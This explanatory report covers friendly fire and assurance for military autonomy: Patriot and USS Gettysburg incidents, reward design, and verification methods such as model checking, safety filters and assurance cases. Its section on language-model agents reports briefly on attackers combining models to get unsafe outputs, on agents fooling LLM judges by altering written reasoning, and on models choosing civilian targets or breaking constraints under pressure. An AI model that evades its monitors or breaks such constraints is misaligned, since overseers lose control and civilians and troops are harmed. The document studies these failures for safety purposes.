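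*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) penalizes friendly fire directly. Its simulated fighters earned between 1 and 2 points for destroying an opponent, lost 2 for destroying a friend, and lost 5 for leaving the map. By the same arithmetic as before, a shot that will hit either an enemy or a friend raises the expected score if the chance of hitting the friend is below a third when destroying an enemy earns 1 point, or below a half when it earns 2. The agents always knew which aircraft were friendly, so the risk came from stray shots rather than mistaken identity.

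The team also tried taking 2 points from the victim as well as from the shooter. In 1,000 fights of two against two, this reduced friendly fire but led to more draws. Selmonaj and colleagues kept the original reward, concluding that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That choice is reasonable for exploring tactics in a simulator, but in a weapon it would mean that a developer had made a decision about soldiers' lives while tuning a reward. The team then trained a "commander" network, which directs each fighter to attack or escape, without any penalty for friendly kills. Its best version won 63.7 per cent of fights of three against three and lost 16.2 per cent.

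Some air-combat research leaves friendly damage out of the reward. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, rewarded a pair of simulated F-16s for pointing at their opponents and having a speed advantage. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres, but neither the reward nor the pilots' review measured whether a shot endangered the other aircraft in the pair.

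### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*.

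The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the British board of inquiry had found the battery was following its self-defence rules of engagement. Several factors had combined: the Tornado's IFF failed, the Patriot system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were wide, and the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that met those criteria. According to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, the criteria were based on the many such missiles available. The Tornado was descending fast from 23,000 feet and was about a minute's flying time from the battery.

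The aircraft's crew probably didn't know that it wasn't transmitting an identification signal. FlightGlobal (2004) reported a suspected power failure in the IFF equipment, which appeared to the crew to be working. The battery also lacked information because vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf. It therefore had to operate in what air-defence units call autonomous mode, without the wider picture of the airspace.

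Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors from the inquiry. Besides those already mentioned, they include the battery's IFF procedures, its firing doctrine and training, airspace control, and orders and instructions.

An American investigation reached a similar view of the crew. They had believed they were defending themselves and had kept to their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and investigators found no negligence. A test of whether the crew obeyed their rules would have passed. In simplified form, those rules amounted to:

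track looks like an anti-radiation missile and no friendly reply → engage in self-defence

A friendly jet diving towards its own base with a failed transponder can meet both conditions. As with the vehicles near the depot, a missing reply is weak evidence of hostility where many contacts are friendly.

A probability ceiling alone wouldn't have been enough, because a crew who hold fire at a real missile may die. If losing the battery's crew is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, and a missile would certainly hit if the crew held fire, firing is the better choice whenever the probability that the target is friendly is below one half. On those assumptions the crew should fire at 9 per cent, but the convoy's ceiling of 1 per cent would forbid it. Someone senior to the crew has to decide how much danger they must accept to protect friendly pilots. Narrower criteria and a working data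 link would make that choice less frequent, because they help to distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft.

Besides the Tornado, a Patriot battery shot down the US Navy pilot Nathan White, killing him as he returned to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's performance in the war a substantial success and found that it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Two of Patriot's eleven apparent shootdowns, nearly one in five, were therefore of friendly aircraft.

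The board concluded that Patriot systems had too much autonomy, in the ordinary sense of acting without people, and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also criticised the identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Nearly two years after the war, the Pentagon still had work to do on these problems. The identification problem was already known before the war, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as puzzled that it "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". By 2005, Pentagon testers were calling for simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, without which a test can't reveal that the criteria for enemy missiles also match a Tornado.

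### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came in to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The strike group had been under attack from Houthi drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before it was hit, and both survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

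The investigation the Navy released in December 2025 describes equipment that had been failing for weeks. The cruiser's IFF displays sometimes showed old data, or no replies in the current military mode. Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, kept dropping out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems too.

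The people on watch believed IFF and Link 16 were working. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

Bayes' rule shows how much those two beliefs mattered. Suppose a crew believes that 1 per cent of approaching contacts are friendly and that friendly aircraft fail to reply 10 per cent of the time. They would then calculate a 0.1 per cent chance that a silent contact is friendly. If half of the contacts are actually returning friendly jets, and the ship's equipment shows no replies from any aircraft, the true chance is 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a crew could apply the rule correctly and still make an error this large because its beliefs were wrong.

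Investigators found failures at several levels. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the strike group whose air defence it directed. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us". The cruiser's captain had low situational awareness, and the report, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), omits the faulty equipment and lists only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group.

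It is harder to tell whether the specification was also at fault. *Gettysburg* uses the Aegis combat system, which lets crews enter firing rules in advance. But the Navy blacked out much of the report, and the public accounts don't give the criteria by which the jets were identified as cruise missiles. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was partly one of interoperability and also affected other ships. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. A software deficiency can mean that programmers failed to meet a requirement or that nobody wrote the right one, and the officers' remarks don't make clear which applies here.

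| Kind of fault | Tornado, 2003 | Super Hornet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Wide missile criteria; weak rules of engagement | Unclear from the redacted report |
| Equipment | The jet's IFF failed; the battery lacked communications equipment | Faults in the ship's IFF and Link 16, and in a radar aircraft |
| Crew and organisation | Firing doctrine, training and airspace control | Faults not passed on to the watch; little joint training; the captain's decision; no prompt cease-fire order |

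Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes the December 2025 release as the latest public record of the incident.

The convoy drone could run a check that would have helped on *Gettysburg*. It has twelve trucks nearby that it knows to be friendly, so it can question them all every few seconds. If each transponder fails independently 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all twelve are silent at once is one in a trillion. Twelve silent trucks would therefore almost certainly mean that the drone's own equipment had failed or that someone was jamming it. The engineer can add a condition:

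□ (launch → at least 8 of the 12 trucks have replied in the last 5 seconds)

With working equipment, the drone would fail this check less than once in 200 attempts. The condition stops the drone from treating its own broken receiver as evidence about a target, but it doesn't make identification more accurate.

### Senator Gallego's questions

Friendly fire has also come up in the debate over the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. On 12 June 2026, a week after the president ordered a rapid revision of it, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions. Gallego (2026) first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. The question covered autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as well as software that only recommends targets to people.

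Gallego also asked whether the department had assessed that adversaries could deliberately provoke such accidents to make the United States lose its bases or overflight rights in allied countries. Another question was how the department was balancing rapid adoption against such manipulation. The remaining questions were about safeguards for civilians in host nations, briefings for allies, and staff to limit and respond to civilian harm.

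Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. The fullest answer to the first question would be the revised directive, which still seems to be unpublished.

The convoy's formula assumes that friends fail to reply 10 per cent of the time and that nobody else replies, but an enemy can make either assumption false. If a jammer silences nine in ten of the friendly vehicles on the remote road but leaves the convoy's own trucks alone, the check on the twelve trucks still passes. The probability that a silent vehicle is friendly rises from 0.5 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, but the drone's software still calculates 0.5 per cent and allows the launch. If attackers capture a working transponder, the drone will treat their pickup as a friend and refuse to fire at it. Testers therefore have to try both attacks, and the commander needs a way to remove a stolen transponder from the list of friends during a mission.

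## Checking an AI system against its specification

Engineers have five main ways to check whether the convoy drone obeys its formulas. The table starts with the broadest guarantee:

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A readable program, a description of its surroundings and a formula | A proof, or a sequence of events that breaks the formula | The description includes every event that matters |
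| Neural-network verification | A trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output | A proof, an input that breaks the condition, or no answer in time | The range matches what the sensors deliver |
| Runtime assurance | Each command, the drone's current state and a constraint | A command that keeps the constraint | Accurate sensors and a sound model of the drone's motion |
| Simulation search | A simulator, a range of conditions and a formula | A violation, or none found | The simulator is realistic |
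| Field testing | The finished drone and its crew | Results for the conditions tried | Real missions resemble the tests |

Methods that cover more cases tend to be less realistic. A model checker covers every case, but in a simplified world, whereas field tests in the real world cover only a few.

### Model checking the decision logic

Suppose a readable program decides when the drone launches. It selects a target, checks that the commander's latest confirmation is less than two seconds old, aims and fires. Engineers give the model checker this program and the formula for confirmations. They add that confirmations may stop at any moment and that aiming may take up to a second. The checker tries every order of events and reports this one:

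1. The drone selects a pickup when the latest confirmation is 1.5 seconds old, so the check passes.
2. The commander withdraws authorisation, and no more confirmations arrive.
3. The drone aims for one second.
4. It launches with a confirmation that is 2.5 seconds old.

The program checked the right condition too early, much as the simulated pilot in the Rules of the Air study kept an old fuel reading. If the engineers move the check to the moment of launch, the model checker can prove that no order of events in the model breaks the rule.

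The number of cases grows quickly with the number of facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts have over a billion combinations. Tools can group many of these together, but they can't do the same for every possible camera image. The proof also doesn't cover anything the engineers left out, so if they forgot that the drone's computer can restart in flight, the checker won't test what happens when it does.

### Proofs about a neural network

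Verification tools for neural networks calculate with ranges of numbers instead of single inputs. For example, a tiny network might have one input x, between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation only shows that their sum is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the property. A network with n such neurons could need up to 2ⁿ cases, so good tools calculate tighter ranges to avoid most of the splits.

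For the drone's vision network, engineers might take a photograph of an unarmed farmer and require the label to stay "unarmed" when every pixel's brightness changes by up to 1 per cent. A proof of this would cover more images than testers could ever try, but all of them would be slight variations on one photograph. It would not cover the farmer turning around or picking up a shovel, and engineers can't extend it to all images of farmers because nobody has a formula that describes them.

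Tools for verifying neural networks have become easier to compare. Ladner and colleagues describe how the annual verification competition uses one standard file format for networks and another for specifications. These shared formats help engineers pass the same property to several tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems.

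These methods are still poorly suited to very large models. Zheng and colleagues recommend focusing proofs on the smaller components around such a model and on the interfaces between them. A vision component, for instance, should report how uncertain its answer is and the conditions under which that answer holds, and return "unknown" when those conditions fail. The rest of the drone's software could then hold fire when it receives "unknown".

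### A monitor, a backup controller and a switch

Runtime assurance does not require proving anything about the steering network. In one version, the Simplex architecture, the network outputs a command and a monitor predicts where the drone would be one step later. If the drone could still be kept safe from there, a switch passes the command on. Otherwise the switch transfers control to a simple backup controller, which for the convoy drone might brake and hover.

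The monitor needs a test for whether a state is safe. Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance and store them as a formula, which is quick to check but hard to find for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight. It accepts the network's command only if, after carrying it out, the drone could still use the backup to reach a known safe condition without breaking a constraint. Hovering is one such condition for this drone. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup might end with it circling over empty ground.

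Hobbs and colleagues point out that in the second design, even the backup controller does not always have to work. If it fails to find a new escape route, the monitor rejects the network's command and the drone follows the last route that passed the check.

A drone at the edge of its safe set might switch between the network and the backup many times a second, which wears out motors and shakes the camera. Engineers can keep the backup in control until a release condition is met, as in the F-16's ground-collision system, or replace the switch with a filter.

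### The smallest change that keeps the drone safe

Like the safety filter in the MIL-HDBK-516C argument, this filter changes unsafe commands as little as possible. Its barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The barrier condition is:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The margin h may shrink no faster than k × h, where k is a constant that engineers choose. This limit falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the edge. Hobbs and colleagues give a more general form, which can replace k × h with another increasing function of h that is zero at the edge.

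For the drone that flies straight at a parked truck, with its 30-metre limit and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the barrier function at distance d and speed v is:

h = d − 30 − v²/10

The last term is the stopping distance. If a is the drone's acceleration towards the truck, also at most 5, h changes at a rate of −v − v × a/5. Putting this into the barrier condition gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

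a ≤ 5 × (k × h/v − 1)

With k = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the truck | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 80 | 5 (no restriction) |
| 110 m | 40 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 90 m | 20 | −2.5 (brake at half strength) |
| 70 m | 0 | −5 (brake fully) |

If the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 when the truck is 110 metres away, the filter changes the command to 0. If the network outputs a command to brake at 1, the filter does not change it. A switch with the same safe set would do nothing until about 70 metres and then brake as hard as possible. A larger k makes the filter behave more like the switch. With k = 1, the filter would not restrict the drone at this speed until 110 metres.

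At the edge of the safe set, the filter requires full braking, which the drone can always apply. This is why h has to include the stopping distance. If h were just d − 30, its rate of change would depend only on the drone's speed, which no command can change instantly.

The filter keeps the drone at the required distance whatever the network proposes, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But the proof covers only the constraint in the formula. A drone that stays 30 metres from the truck can still hit a soldier standing 40 metres in front of the truck. Engineers can add a constraint for soldiers, but the filter must then satisfy both constraints at once. They can build one planner that handles all the constraints together, which takes a lot of computation, or run separate monitors and respond to the most urgent danger first. Separate monitors are easier to verify,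 but avoiding one danger may make the drone violate another constraint.

The proof also depends on the drone's measurements being accurate. If its rangefinder reads 10 metres too far, the filter will let the drone come within 20 metres of the truck while every calculation shows it obeying the rule. If the drone can brake at only 4 metres per second squared with missiles aboard, it needs 50 metres to stop, so braking from 70 metres away also brings it within 20 metres of the truck. Engineers can increase the distance limit to allow for both errors if they know how large the errors can be. Hobbs and colleagues also describe monitors for failed sensors, but these look for missing signals and impossible readings, so they would not detect a rangefinder error of 10 metres.

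### Searching simulations and testing in the field

Testers can look for such combinations of errors in a simulator, using the kind of search program used in requirement mining. The program searches by following a formula's margin, which works well when the margin changes smoothly. But if the drone comes too close only when the vision network suddenly labels a truck as a barn, the margin may stay large until the label changes, leaving the program nothing to follow. Testers therefore also need random runs and hand-picked cases that look difficult.

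To estimate how often a drone would violate its specification, testers have to sample conditions about as often as they would occur on missions, or correct for the difference. A program that searches for violations favours conditions likely to cause them, so 40 failures in 200 runs doesn't mean the drone would fail on 20 per cent of missions.

Combining tests with proofs can provide stronger evidence from the same number of runs. Suppose engineers prove that the drone keeps its distance whenever its position error is below 5 metres. Testers then only have to measure how often the error exceeds 5 metres, which they can do on ordinary flights without staging thousands of near collisions. *ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework for combining tests and proofs in this way. On two example systems, it gave a stronger result than simulation alone for the same amount of testing, under assumptions that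 its developers consider reasonable.

Field tests give the narrowest guarantee, but they include the real rangefinder, real dust and a tired crew. They can also provide the braking and sensor figures that the other methods assume. But they are impractical for showing that a failure is very rare. Civil aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it happens less than once in a billion flight hours, and by a common rule of thumb, showing this would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

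Who runs the tests also matters. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's operational-test office, DOT&E, describes the office's mission as providing timely, rigorous and independent evaluations.

### DARPA's attempt to build more checkable AI

Runtime assurance can keep a drone safe but prevent it from completing its mission. If the steering network often makes poor proposals, the backup will keep taking over, and a drone that keeps braking for shadows can't escort a convoy. *ANSR*, from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, gives this as one reason for the agency's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme. Another reason is that engineers who find a defect in a learned system can only retrain it, which may not remove the defect.

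ANSR's researchers combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. DARPA wants these systems to be robust to ordinary and hostile disturbances, come with evidence about safety and risk, and behave predictably with respect to a specification. The programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, defined trust as confidence in "an autonomous system's ability to perform an underspecified task". On that definition, operators will have to trust a system in situations its specification does not cover.

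DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists eight universities and companies that were to develop algorithms for the ANSR program, four of which were also to work on assurance methods. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was to test the results. One participant, the research institute SRI, received $5.4 million and is developing TrinityNS, a framework that joins large pretrained models to logic programming, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. ANSR money also supported work on neural-network verification, according to the acknowledgements of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

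The clearest published result comes from Monash University. Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *NEUSIS*, gave a simulated drone five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a neighbourhood 500 metres square. Neural networks detected the cars, a symbolic world model combined the sightings and discarded impossible ones (such as a car inside a wall), and a planner decided where to search. The drone succeeded if it reported a car within 5 metres of its true position:

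| System | Cars found |
|---|---|
| Baseline vision and planning | 29.6% |
| New planner only | 31.7% |
| New vision only | 36.2% |
| New vision and world model | 36.3% |
| New vision and planner | 40.3% |
| All three | 61.8% |

The world model added almost nothing with the old planner but over 21 percentage points with the new one, which supports DARPA's idea that the parts need to work together. However, this evidence is about searching and doesn't provide assurance. Only about 60 per cent of the identifications in the complete system's final reports were correct, which would be far too few for choosing targets. The drone also started with a perfect map of the walls, trees and roads.

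*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) tested a similar combination for choosing drone landing sites in 72 simulated scenarios and 100 trials with real hardware connected to a simulation. Experts could change the system's safety rules without retraining its vision network, and it assessed sites more reliably than the lightweight learned systems tested against it. Its main weakness, like the ethical governor's, was that vision errors meant the rules were applied to false facts.

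DARPA planned ANSR in three phases, starting in game-like environments and ending with a live exercise in which a fully autonomous system would carry out a reconnaissance mission. DARPA does not appear to have published results from that exercise. ANSR's budget rose from $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million for 2026. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) attributes the drop to a reorganisation of the budget and, probably, to the programme nearing its end.

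DARPA has since started a separate programme on high-assurance learning and reasoning. Grosof (2026) presented it to possible bidders in February, in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. Proposals were due in April, and one example use is planning courses of action, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

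### Language-model agents in command and control

Planning is also where armed forces are adopting language models fastest. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing testing methods could fulfil such a promise.

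A review of 240 documented testing practices found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. Testers assume that they can bound what a system might do, specify its inputs and list the tools it will use. They also assume that repeated runs are comparable, that old evidence stays valid and that the system keeps the same objective. Finally, they assume that the whole system behaves as its parts would suggest and that a person can supervise it.

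An agent that maintains a picture of the battlefield may store its own guesses alongside real observations and pass both to the next watch officer without marking which is which. The stored guesses also affect what the agent does next. Nobody repeats the tests because the software version hasn't changed, even though the agent no longer behaves as it did when it passed them.

In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone had complied less than 3 per cent of the time. Using another language model to judge an agent is also risky. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent.

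The paper proposes two methods that resemble the earlier ones for the drone. An *executable constraint* is a precise rule that a separate program checks before the model's output becomes an action. If an agent at battalion headquarters tries to send the convoy drone after a pickup, the program can block the order unless an officer has approved that target. Engineers can verify the policy once, before deployment, and compare each action with it later. This works only for actions that the policy names, so an agent that may not order a strike might still be allowed to redraw the area in which the drone can fire, with the same result.

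A *probabilistic contract* states the minimum probability that an agent will produce a specified output when given suitable inputs. For example, it might state that an agent will correctly copy a position from a report at least 99 per cent of the time. If a plan takes 20 such steps and their errors are independent, this guarantees only about an 82 per cent chance of completing the plan without an error. In practice, each step's output becomes the next step's input, so errors may not be independent.

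Richard and colleagues recommend both methods for limits on what an agent may do. A commander's goal stated in ordinary language is too vague to prove anything about. A rule that an officer must approve every strike may achieve little if the officer approves everything. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest recording how often officers reject a recommendation, and why.

### Measuring breaches of targeting law

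A benchmark from the Oxford Internet Institute shows one way to measure AI models against targeting law. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 act as nations in 90 multi-turn crisis simulations across three regions. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, so one measure counts how often a model chose such targets. Another counts how often it chose targets with both civilian and military uses, and two more track the average and highest civilian casualties expected from its strikes.

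All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a turn or two would have missed the increase.

The benchmark measures distinction more directly than proportionality. Counting strikes on civilian objects is simple once someone has labelled each target, but a casualty value doesn't show whether the harm was excessive compared with the military advantage. The models were general-purpose and had not been adapted for military use, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted models would behave.

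Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these rates are not estimates for late-2026 models. But greater ability may not have solved the problem. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, not specific to targeting, in which many leading models broke constraints under pressure to get results, and newer generations were not reliably safer.

### Putting the evidence together in an assurance case

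None of these methods is enough alone, so engineers combine their results in an assurance case. Richard and colleagues divide one into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the claim that the convoy drone stays at least 30 metres from every truck, it might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every steering command passes through the filter | Model checking of the software's modes |
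| The filter keeps the distance if the drone brakes hard enough and the range error is small | Mathematical proof |
| The drone brakes that hard with both missiles aboard | Flight tests |
| The range error stays small in dust | Flight tests |
| Gusts and computer delays don't break the rule | Simulation search with no violation found |

Here the flight tests support assumptions that the proof needs. For language-model agents, Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest of the three parts, because good test results may not predict how an agent behaves in service. They think evidence can still support narrow claims if it has an expiry date and someone is responsible for the remaining doubts.

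Critics object that people can write an assurance case to support a conclusion they have already reached. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has warned that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

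Defenders of assurance cases reply that someone independent should try to refute the argument. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod review, partly to provide this kind of challenge. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, which endorsed the work without properly checking it. Besides independence, a challenger needs access to the evidence, time to repeat some of the tests, and the authority to delay approval.

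A good challenger would soon notice that the claim about the convoy drone covers every truck, but the proof assumes that the truck is parked. If the drone is 70 metres from a truck and moving towards it at 20 metres per second, it needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop, which leaves 30 metres between it and a parked truck. But a truck driving towards the drone at 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in those four seconds.
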